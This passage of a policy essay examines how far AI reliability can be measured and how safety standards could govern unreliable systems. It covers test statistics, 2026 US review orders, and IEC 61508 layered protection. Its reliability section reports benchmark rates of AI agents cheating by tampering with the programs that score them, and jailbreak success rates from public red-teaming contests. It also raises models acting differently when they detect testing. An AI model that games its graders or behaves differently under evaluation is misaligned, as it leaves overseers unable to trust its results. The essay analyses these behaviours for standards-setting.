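Waymo obtained most of its evidence by carrying passengers on public roads. If regulators had required 275 million clean miles before the first passenger, Waymo would probably never have collected that evidence. Learning from deployment is tolerable when failures happen one at a time and insurers can count them, but it helps little with a failure so serious that even one would be unacceptable.

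### Where AI strains the arithmetic

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and a test of an AI model may contain far fewer of these than it seems to. Suppose a tester writes 300 questions and has software rephrase each one in 100 ways. If the model treats all the phrasings of a question alike, the 30,000 trials count as only 300 independent ones, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below 1 per cent rather than below one in 10,000. Failures may not be independent after release either, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model with the same flaws, and one unusual event could make them all fail on the same day.

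Trials must also resemble real use, and someone must grade them correctly. A grader who misses half of all failures doubles the number of clean trials a tester needs. Even widely used tests can have many errors in their answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found mistakes or ambiguities in the other 24.

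Strictly speaking, an update sets the count back to zero, since the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. A developer who releases a model every three months can repeat a 30,000-trial test each time if a computer does the grading, but nobody can repeat 271 million miles of driving for each new version. Waymo's record is an average over the versions the company has used, so it predicts the next version's performance only if updates rarely make the driving worse.

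The arithmetic also assumes that no one is trying to cause a failure. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. Its public record of the results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, was launched in December 2026 and lists 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and real attackers also learn from attempts that nearly worked.

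Finally, a model may behave differently in tests than in real use if it can distinguish the two. No number of passed tests would then establish how it behaves in real use.

### Weighting tests by operating conditions

Reliability researchers have a partial remedy for unrepresentative tests. They divide the situations that a system will meet into groups, estimate the failure rate in each group, and weight each rate by how often the group occurs in use. For the delivery robot described earlier, suppose that collisions happen once in 100,000 trips in dry weather, once in 10,000 in rain and once in 1,000 in snow. In a city where 90 per cent of trips are dry, 9 per cent rainy and 1 per cent snowy, the overall rate is

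(0.90 × 0.00001) + (0.09 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.001) = 0.000028

or about one collision in 36,000 trips. In a colder city with 70 per cent dry trips, 10 per cent rainy and 20 per cent snowy, the same robot would collide about once in 4,600 trips. A single failure rate without operating conditions attached would mislead buyers in at least one of the cities. The method can also save time, because testers can seek out snow instead of waiting for it to make up its small share of ordinary trips.

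In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues adapted this approach to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as images into categories. A classifier may label one picture correctly and mislabel an almost identical one, so their method also estimates what proportion of slight variations on an input the model gets wrong. It combines this with how often each kind of input occurs to estimate the probability of error on a random input in use. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, among other cases.

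The result is only as accurate as the estimate of what the system will meet. An operator can survey a city's weather and pavements, or the objects an underwater vehicle is likely to pass, but nobody can make a comparable survey for a general-purpose agent. If the system fails in rare situations, a small error in the estimate of how often they occur can also change the result greatly.

### Current measurements of AI reliability

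Researchers have recently started to measure whether models succeed every time, not just how often they succeed on average. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 per cent when the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

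Part of the drop is arithmetic, since at a 3 per cent error rate only about 89 per cent of runs of four contain no mistakes. Kelly and colleagues also built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. This makes mistakes more common than in a random sample of easy questions, so the scores are not failure rates for everyday use. The distribution of errors may be more useful to a standards committee than the scores. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a committee might reasonably treat a model that reads gauges differently from one that reads text.

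Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks. They also rephrased instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail. One of their 12 measures scores consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

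Models released over a 24-month period showed only small gains in a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability. Most handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. The newest models broke rules less often and predicted their own chances of success more accurately.

An agent that fails a task every time also scores 1 for consistency, so the finding is easy to misread. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy, which rose substantially over the same period. By the usual engineering definition of reliability, the models did become more reliable on these tasks, though not much more consistent. A standard for agents that work unsupervised may need to test for both accuracy and consistency, because people can plan around a predictable failure more easily than a random one.

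Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
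| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the individual rates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios run five times each, the 125 clean runs would show only that its rate was below about 2.4 per cent. If repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 25 independent trials, and the bound would be about 11 per cent.

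The measured rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a similar test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Neither figure is the model's rate in ordinary work, because nobody knows how often similar temptations arise there. A committee could still require a maximum rate on a named test, as long as nobody presented it as the rate in use.

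### Long tasks and small error rates

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants the cheating rate to be "very close to 0%", because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Ordinary mistakes accumulate in the same way. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). To complete 99 out of 100 such tasks without a mistake, it would need to get about 9,999 out of 10,000 steps right.

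This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that can notice and fix their mistakes, such as a program that fails to run. A tester can avoid this problem by counting finished tasks instead of steps. Completing about 300 independent tasks without a failure would show that an agent fails on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks, however many steps each one takes. But creating and grading 300 realistic tasks is hard when each would take a skilled person a day.

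### Failure rates that testing can establish now

For a well-defined task, grading the trials often limits a test more than running them does. The table assumes that a person takes two minutes to grade each trial and that the system never fails.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
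| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 million |

A hospital could establish that no more than one note in 10,000 contains a dose error with about half a year of one person's work. Establishing the limit suggested earlier, one in 100,000, would take five or six people working for a year, and they would have to finish before the supplier replaced the software. Testers can establish lower rates where a computer can check the answers or a large fleet reports every failure. Waymo had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, which is enough evidence to show that its past rate was below about one per 35 million miles on the streets where it drove.

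The presupposition argument's fourth premise is therefore false for many narrow uses of AI, where people agree on what counts as a failure, can sample real inputs and can freeze the version they test. It holds when failures must happen less than once in a billion hours, which is in the range that the highest safety integrity levels require, but at that rate it holds for conventional software too. It also holds for general-purpose agents in open-ended use, especially when someone may be trying to make them fail.

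## The argument that standards are needed most when reliability is poor

Testing cannot establish how reliable a general-purpose agent is in open-ended use, but companies sell such agents and people rely on them anyway. The necessity argument begins from this situation:

1. Unreliable systems affect people whether or not anyone has written a standard for them.
2. Without a standard, someone still decides which systems to release and on what terms, using criteria that nobody has stated.
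3. A standard can limit use, demand evidence and require reporting without certifying that a system is reliable.
4. Such duties produce the evidence of reliability that is missing.
5. A standard that no current system passes is still a meaningful standard.
6. So people should write safety standards now, and the need is greatest where reliability is poor or unknown.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that an early standard does less harm than no standard. Most critics attack this assumption rather than the numbered steps.

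The harm described in the first step had already begun by 2023. In testimony published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two lawyers who were fined for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. But a government can also ban a system, as Stanovsky and colleagues would do with autonomous AI in medical devices. The first step therefore holds where the alternative to a standard is unrestricted sale. Supporters of a ban can reject it, though they would still need to specify which systems the ban covers.

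### Who decided in the summer of 2026

The United States is an example of what can happen when a government worries about a technology and has no standard for it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back, fearing it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

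The order gave three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for such models. Developers who took part would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence.

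The government then restricted two companies' models before it had finished the framework. According to Russell's account in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and a private version, Mythos 5, three days after their release because they had shown skill at cyberattacks in testing. The shutdown lasted nineteen days. The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* describes the order as a decision to withhold Fable from foreigners, whereas other accounts describe it as a withdrawal of public access. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies for two weeks at the government's request.

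Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who had contributed to the administration's AI strategy, wrote about these restrictions in June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the voluntary programme was really compulsory licensing, and that nobody, including the officials who granted the licences, knew the requirements. He predicted that officials would refuse every request to release a model to the general public until some standard gave them a sense that such models were safe.

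Ball's prediction that officials would keep answering "no" was too strong. Fable was generally available again by the beginning of July, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended too, although the government had published no standard. The reversals still support the second step of the necessity argument, because officials first refused and then agreed without publishing their criteria for either decision.

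The episode shows that developers and their customers cannot count on the government staying out while experts wait for a technology to mature. Universities, hospitals and banks build services on these models, and those that depended on Anthropic's learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an important supplier. The episode does not show that a standard would have led to better decisions. The government may have had good reasons for both, and it could have used its export powers even if a standard had existed.

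### Publishing the criteria without knowing the failure rate

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) proposes criteria for judging whether the review follows rules or depends on officials' discretion.

| Question | Situation in early August 2026 | De Mooy's proposal |
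|---|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Classified tests and no public threshold | State publicly which capabilities trigger a review and what evidence is needed |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days, with no clear start and no stated consequence of overrunning | Set a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power |
| Who gets access to a restricted model? | About 100 organisations, chosen by unpublished criteria | Publish the criteria |
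| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No defined route to having a model reinstated | Give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority |
| What does the public learn? | The White House intends to keep the framework secret | Publish yearly figures, report to Congress and announce restrictions promptly |

De Mooy would let the tests themselves stay secret. She cites the precedent of export control, where the US government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could check whether the rules applied to its product without learning how the government would examine it.

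None of her criteria requires anyone to know how often a model fails. A supporter of the presupposition argument could accept all five and still say that they describe fair procedure rather than safety. That is partly right, since a government could follow all five and still approve a dangerous model. If the evidence is inconclusive when the deadline passes, the model is released by default, which favours the developer. The rule Russell wants would keep that model off the market. A standard has to assign the burden of proof, and that choice matters more when reliability is poorly known, because more cases will be inconclusive.

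### Standards of the form "not X until Y"

A conditional standard can govern a system without certifying it. Its trigger determines which systems it applies to, and its obligation often takes the form "a developer may not do X until Y". For example, if a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there, its developer may not release it until outside specialists have spent a month checking the company's security.

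The trigger can be a direct test of a dangerous capability or a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used in training. A direct test measures the danger more closely, but it has to count abilities that a user could easily unlock. A model that refuses to write malicious code only because of a removable filter still has the capability. One company's testers may also miss in a month abilities that thousands of users will find in a year. A regulator who cannot wait that long may have to extrapolate from the abilities of earlier models.

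In the rule, X might be connecting the model to the internet, giving it to more than a certain number of users, or publishing its weights, which would let anyone run it. Y might be that a fixed period has passed, that testers with a stated budget have found no hazard of a specified kind, or that a regulator has accepted the developer's written case for safety.

These conditions require very different amounts of knowledge. Requiring an agent to stop every eight hours until a person tells it to continue reduces the damage it can do before somebody notices, whatever its failure rate. But a regulator who has to decide whether to accept a case for safety needs a way to judge it, and the presupposition argument applies to that judgement just as it applied to a performance standard.

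Rules that require a developer to fix whatever testers find and then retest until the testers find nothing can let a dangerous model pass by luck. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each round by luck, and the fixes achieve nothing, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of five rounds (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67). A committee can lower this chance by requiring a longer test after each failure.

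Penalties can also encourage developers to look for dangers. If a regulator can fine a company for releasing a model that later turns out to have the triggering capability, the company gains less by testing carelessly and reporting that it found nothing.

### Learning through use

Ball thinks people can learn what good safety practice is only through experience: "You cannot purely think your way to safety". He compares AI with software in its early days, when nobody could have invented today's cybersecurity industry. Anthropic released Fable with tight restrictions on what it would do, and Ball thinks wide use would have shown the company how to loosen some of them without making Fable less safe.

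Engineers of driverless cars have a similar problem. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026), an essay in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, discusses a standard from the engineering body IEEE on the assumptions that driverless cars make about other road users. By Yoo's count, the standard lists 23 attributes that people can verify by inspection and six that only real-world use can demonstrate. A rule that required evidence of every attribute before release would prevent engineers from collecting the evidence for those six.

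This is a good objection to an all-or-nothing standard, but a committee can also regulate how quickly use expands. Suppose that a system has completed *n* uses without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the standard then allows *k* times as many uses in the next stage, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most about

(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*

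The upper limit is about 30 failures for a tenfold expansion and about six for a doubling. The committee can choose the expansion factor *k* according to how many failures people would tolerate, without first establishing that the system is reliable. Each stage completed without a failure then supports a lower estimate of the failure rate.

As with any test, the early uses must resemble later ones and somebody must detect the failures. If one failure could bring down a national power grid, even *k* = 1 allows too much risk.

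Evidence also has to reach people who can use it. De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the government body that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments. If developers must submit models for secret review, officials may learn a great deal while customers and other developers learn nothing. The fourth step is therefore plausible for a standard with public reporting but doubtful for one without it. The histories of boilers and twin-engine aircraft offer a fuller test.

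### A standard that nothing passes

Russell has defended the fifth step repeatedly. He told the senators in 2023 that the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches rests on the same principle, that providers must show a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. He added that if this is not possible, "so be it."

In a later submission to the Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell conceded that "safe" is too vague to be a requirement. He proposed that developers instead prove that their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a system could satisfy all of them and still cause harm.

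In a January 2026 webinar, Stuart Russell said AI companies answer that they do not know how to comply with any limit on risk. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises his reply, in which he asked listeners to imagine airlines that bred giant birds instead of building aircraft. The birds keep eating passengers, and when the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the airlines say they can give no guarantees because nobody understands how the birds work. Russell thinks the maker's ignorance in such a case counts against the product and gives the regulator no reason to drop the requirement.

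This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it matches Holtman's view of standards that no product can meet. But such a standard still has to state what a product would have to do to pass, and some of Russell's proposed prohibitions do not. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with eight others, acknowledges that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because the value of advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. Defamation is also hard to define, because the law on it varies from country to country.

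Russell conceded more in his 2023 testimony, where he said that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, the danger that worries him most. He recommended the simpler prohibitions partly for their effect on research. In remarks reported by Fortune (2023), he argued that companies would have a huge incentive to design systems that obey the rules if regulators could remove an offending system from the market and fine its developer 10 per cent of annual revenue.

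That incentive depends on developers believing that they can eventually comply. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposed standards that become stricter as systems combine more autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one of these would need a safety audit. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below an authorised number. A system strong in all three would need a mathematical proof that it would never resist being turned off.

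The institute placed OpenAI's o3 model in the second group, so an existing model would have needed a number that no accepted method could produce. The institute expects strict standards to drive innovation, and thinks AI may soon write programs along with proofs that they are correct. If developers do not find such methods, the standard would in effect ban these systems until they met a stated condition. Some supporters would welcome that, but they should also weigh the benefits lost by banning the systems.

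Russell's comparison with nuclear power is less convincing when he puts numbers on it. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports his claim that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, while some engineers at AI companies put the probability of human extinction at 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", but these figures give a factor of 6 to 7 million. More importantly, the nuclear figure is a yearly limit backed by engineering analysis, whereas the AI figure reflects personal opinions about an unstated period. Those opinions may justify caution, but they don't measure how far AI falls short of a standard.

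### Comparing AI with the real alternative

A committee that does not want to ban a technology must set a standard that some systems can meet. Yoo argues that the committee should compare AI with what people would otherwise use, rather than with zero risk. Even a model that is 99.999 per cent accurate averages ten mistakes in a million uses. He takes the comparison from the Productivity Commission, an advisory body to the Australian government, which would judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver and a diagnostic tool against a doctor working without one.

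The hospital dictation software described earlier got a drug dose wrong in one note out of 200. If the hospital's typists made such mistakes in one note out of 100, the software would halve the errors, and a rule that kept it out would harm patients. If the typists made them in one note out of 1,000, the software would cause five times as many. A committee could write this comparison into a standard today if hospitals measured their typists as carefully as their software.

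The approach answers part of the presupposition argument, because a system does not need to be highly reliable to be better than its alternative. But the result can depend on which alternative is used for comparison. A new diagnostic tool might improve on a doctor working alone and still be worse than an older tool the hospital could buy instead. An average can also hide how the risk is distributed among people, as it did with airbags.

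Comparing an AI agent with human workers leads to strict limits on entirely new dangers. A company that employs people instead of an agent faces no risk that the agent will copy itself to outside computers, so the Productivity Commission's method would count all of that risk against the agent's benefits. The same method could support a limit on extinction risk close to the one in 100 million per year that Russell has suggested, even though he and the commission disagree about how much regulation AI needs.

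### False assurance

Critics also worry about safety-washing, the use of audits, standards or promises to make a product look safer than it is. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that the current way of writing audit standards for AI is "actively harmful" because it multiplies inconsistent standards that companies ignore. When many standards exist, a company can also choose the easiest and advertise that it complies. David Manheim, the lead author, also wants people to demand standards from AI companies. He and his colleagues object to having many fixed standards that nobody is responsible for keeping adequate.

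The American review could create false assurance in this way. De Mooy suggests that the government could attract companies by letting them say their models had successfully completed the review. The classified tests concern cybersecurity, but a hospital that heard a model had passed a government review might trust the model's medical advice more.

Russell's warning that his requirements are not sufficient for safety helps only if buyers read it. Committees can do more to prevent false assurance by choosing the kind of standard carefully. A certificate can lead people to stop checking, whereas a rule that limits a company's number of users or makes it report accidents gives the company little to advertise. Companies can also claim to be safe without any standard. In July 2023 leading developers signed voluntary commitments that listed unacceptable behaviours by AI systems, but by Russell's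 account they promised only to "give significant attention" to those behaviours. The risk of false assurance is therefore a strong reason not to certify systems on thin evidence, but a much weaker reason to avoid restrictions and reporting duties.

### Rules that are premature or soon obsolete

Premature standardisation means fixing a practice before people know whether it is the right one. Australia's Productivity Commission warned that rules based on typical uses and harms are likely either to miss the real harms, which are still unknown, or to cost more than they are worth. The Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but by the end of 2025 it had decided not to proceed with them for now.

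Manheim and colleagues give an example of a harm that early rules would have missed. People assumed that language models that only produced text could not carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which connected several copies of a model so they could pursue a plan together. Nobody auditing the model for its existing uses had tested for this.

Regulators can also choose the wrong trigger. An earlier American federal threshold covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>. This measure is attractive because developers can measure the figure and know it before training begins. But De Mooy points out that companies can arrange their training to stay below the threshold, better algorithms achieve more with the same computing, and further training can add abilities at little cost. She would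 use such a threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and a power to update the criteria.

Even a good standard may not last. In June 2026, Ball thought that a standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. Manheim and colleagues make the same point about ChatGPT, which within a year gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images. They propose a permanent board, like those that set accounting rules, to keep revising audit methods. The board would also examine how companies develop their models, since rules about accident reports or staff who can stop a release should stay relevant longer than a list of test questions.

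Frequent revision makes rules harder to plan for. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. A regulator could promise to apply the rules in force when training began, but those rules would not cover any danger discovered since then. Some conflict between keeping rules stable and keeping them current seems unavoidable. Ball still wants clear, predictable regulation to replace the uncertainty of that summer.

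### Rules written by the companies they bind

Much of the expertise needed to write AI standards is inside the companies that would have to follow them. Ball knew of nobody in the Trump administration with experience of frontier AI development. The government had hired someone from the industry to run CAISI, but senior officials dismissed him within days. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded testing body, although he does not want it to be purely an industry body.

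Critics expect such arrangements to produce weak rules. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes self-regulation as practically the same as no regulation, and dismisses the nonbinding commitment that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Yoo accepts that industry can capture a standards committee but points out that it can also capture a government regulator.

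Companies can also influence decisions that follow no written rule. De Mooy warns that official discretion depends on relationships, which small firms and researchers are unlikely to have. If a large developer persuades a committee to set a lenient threshold, its competitors and critics can at least read and challenge it, which they cannot do with a private agreement between the developer and an official.

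## Safety standards that assume a component cannot be trusted

Most of the standards discussed so far would test the AI itself or restrict what people may do with it. Engineers can instead assume that a component may fail at any moment and rely on something else for safety. Industrial standards have taken this approach for decades, so they are a good test of the claim that a safety standard requires dependable technology.

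### Grades of protection in IEC 61508

The best known of these standards is IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic systems, including software, that protect people from machinery and industrial plant. It separates the equipment, such as a chemical reactor, from the control system that runs it, and both from the safety functions, each of which has a defined job, such as cutting off the heat when the reactor gets too hot. The standard allows the control system to be unreliable as long as the safety functions reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

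Each safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) explains that the standard has two scales because an hourly failure rate does not suit a device that may go unused for years until an emergency.

| SIL | Dangerous failures, for a function in frequent or constant use | Failures when needed, for a function that rarely has to act |
|---|---|---|
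| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Different parts of one installation may need different safety integrity levels (SILs). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3.

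### Why software gets a grade without a measured failure rate

A relay whose contacts wear out has a random fault. Nobody can say when it will happen, but records from thousands of relays give a good estimate of the rate, and a second relay will probably still work if the first one fails. A systematic fault has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or operating instructions, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone removes the cause. If a program mishandles a temperature of exactly zero, every copy will do the same, so a second copy gives no protection against that fault.

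Software faults are systematic, and testing takes far too long to measure the rare ones. IEC 61508 therefore grades software by how its developers worked. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how the standard's tables set out methods for each step of development, with the choice of methods depending on the SIL. When a company sells SIL 4 software, it is claiming that the developers used the methods experts consider adequate for that level. Nobody needs to have observed the 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure that the rule of three would require.

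The case for relying on such a product rests on long experience of which methods prevent faults in ordinary code. As with aircraft software, it does not rest on a measured failure rate. Many of these methods do not work on neural networks. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a review which found that about 40 per cent of the software safety methods used for cars do not apply to machine-learned models. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) points out that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they have to revalidate the whole system each time.

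*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* suggests that committees could write new tables listing the methods to use for AI at each safety integrity level (SIL). These methods should be as effective for AI as the old ones are for ordinary code at the same SIL, but the paper expresses doubt that anyone can support that claim in practice.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

A table of software methods in IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. People sometimes take this entry to mean that the standard forbids AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as general advice against AI at those levels, arguing that AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and compare with its specification. At SIL 1 the entry neither recommends AI nor advises against it, according to *AI at work* (2021), and another part of the standard describes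 AI as a very efficient aid to predicting and correcting faults.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for a narrower reading, in which the row concerns AI that repairs or rearranges a control system after a fault. Such changes would make the system unpredictable when predictability matters most. The advice does not obviously apply to an AI model that serves as the controller from the start. This reading fits the wording better. "Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden", since a developer can still use the method if they justify it to the assessor.

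The narrower reading doesn't help much, because the standard's other software requirements still apply. In July 2025 Les Chambers asked a mailing list of safety engineers how they could protect the public, given what he called the inexorable replacement of conventional code by language models in safety-critical systems. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, replied that this was quite unlike the world he knew. He said nobody he knew who was working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet its software requirements. He thought code written by a language model would fail too, because the standard has more than 50 documentation requirements and nobody would take seriously a claim that the model had fulfilled them all.

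Ladkin's answer is convincing for code that only the model has checked, but less so when a team lets a model draft the code and then does the reviews, tests and paperwork itself. His answer also supports Holtman's point that a standard can exclude a technology that has no accepted way to comply.

A system that does not comply with a standard can sometimes still be shown to be safe. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, says that companies in Britain normally show that established technology is safe by following standards. Where no suitable standard exists, they can argue the case for safety from first principles, and the guide recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe. It says AI makers will probably need such arguments because their methods differ so much from those in the standards.

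Railways show how far AI models fall short of the reliability that safety standards require. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* puts the typical accuracy of AI models at 80 to 99 per cent and gives this as the reason railways do not use AI where high SILs apply. A model that read one signal a minute with 99 per cent accuracy would make a mistake every 100 minutes on average, whereas a SIL 4 function may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. The comparison is rough, because many misreadings would be harmless or last only until the next reading, but allowing for that could not plausibly close the gap. A draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI but does not change the core requirements.

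### A worked example

A separate protective function can make an unreliable controller acceptable. Suppose an AI model controls the heating of a chemical reactor, and the owner will accept one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Tests have shown that the model lets the reactor overheat at most once in 10,000 hours. A simple cut-off switch, with its own temperature sensor, turns off the heating when the temperature passes a fixed limit.

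An accident now requires the model to overheat the reactor and the switch to fail on the same occasion. If the two failures are independent, the switch may fail once in every 1,000 times that it has to act:

(1 in 10,000 hours) × (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 10 million hours

Dividing the work this way makes the testing feasible. By the rule of three, the model must run for about 30,000 hours without overheating the reactor, which 100 identical reactors could complete in under a fortnight. The switch needs about 3,000 successful trials on a test bench. If both pass, the owner can be at least 90 per cent confident that both limits hold. Showing the same thing by running the complete system would take 30 million accident-free hours, or about 3,400 years on a single reactor.

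The calculation counts the model's tested reliability towards the safety of the whole system. An owner who replaces the model or changes the reactor's operating conditions must leave the model's reliability out of the calculation until the model has passed another 30,000 hours of testing.

A more cautious engineer does not rely on the model at all and assumes that it may try to overheat the reactor at any time. The switch alone must then meet the whole target of no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the minimum requirement for SIL 3. Morikawa and Matsubara describe this arrangement, in which the AI component is classed as not safety-related and the device that monitors it must meet the full SIL that the AI would otherwise have needed.

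This is a much harder requirement for the switch to meet. But a switch has few parts, and engineers know how often each one fails and can work through every combination of failures. The owner can also change the model every week without repeating the safety argument, because the argument doesn't depend on the model.

Giving the AI controller no credit for reliability only partly answers the argument that safety standards presuppose established reliability. A committee can write a standard for a plant whose controller has no established reliability, but the standard still relies on the established reliability of something else, in this case the switch. A safety standard therefore needs at least one part of the system to be dependable, but not every component.

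### Faults that defeat both layers

The worked example assumed that the model and the switch fail independently. If they shared a temperature sensor that read too low, the model would keep heating and the switch would not act. A power failure or careless maintenance could also disable both. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore require engineers to look for common causes of failure, and for failures that spread from one component to the other, before treating the AI as unrelated to safety.

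Let *c* be the share of the model's unsafe actions whose cause also disables the switch. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is then

0.0001 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.001]

If *c* is 1 per cent, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 910,000 hours, which is 11 times the permitted rate. If *c* is one in 2,000, the owner can meet the target only if the switch otherwise fails no more than about once in 2,000 demands. If *c* is one in 1,000, shared causes use up the entire allowance, so even a switch that never failed for any other reason would only just meet the target.

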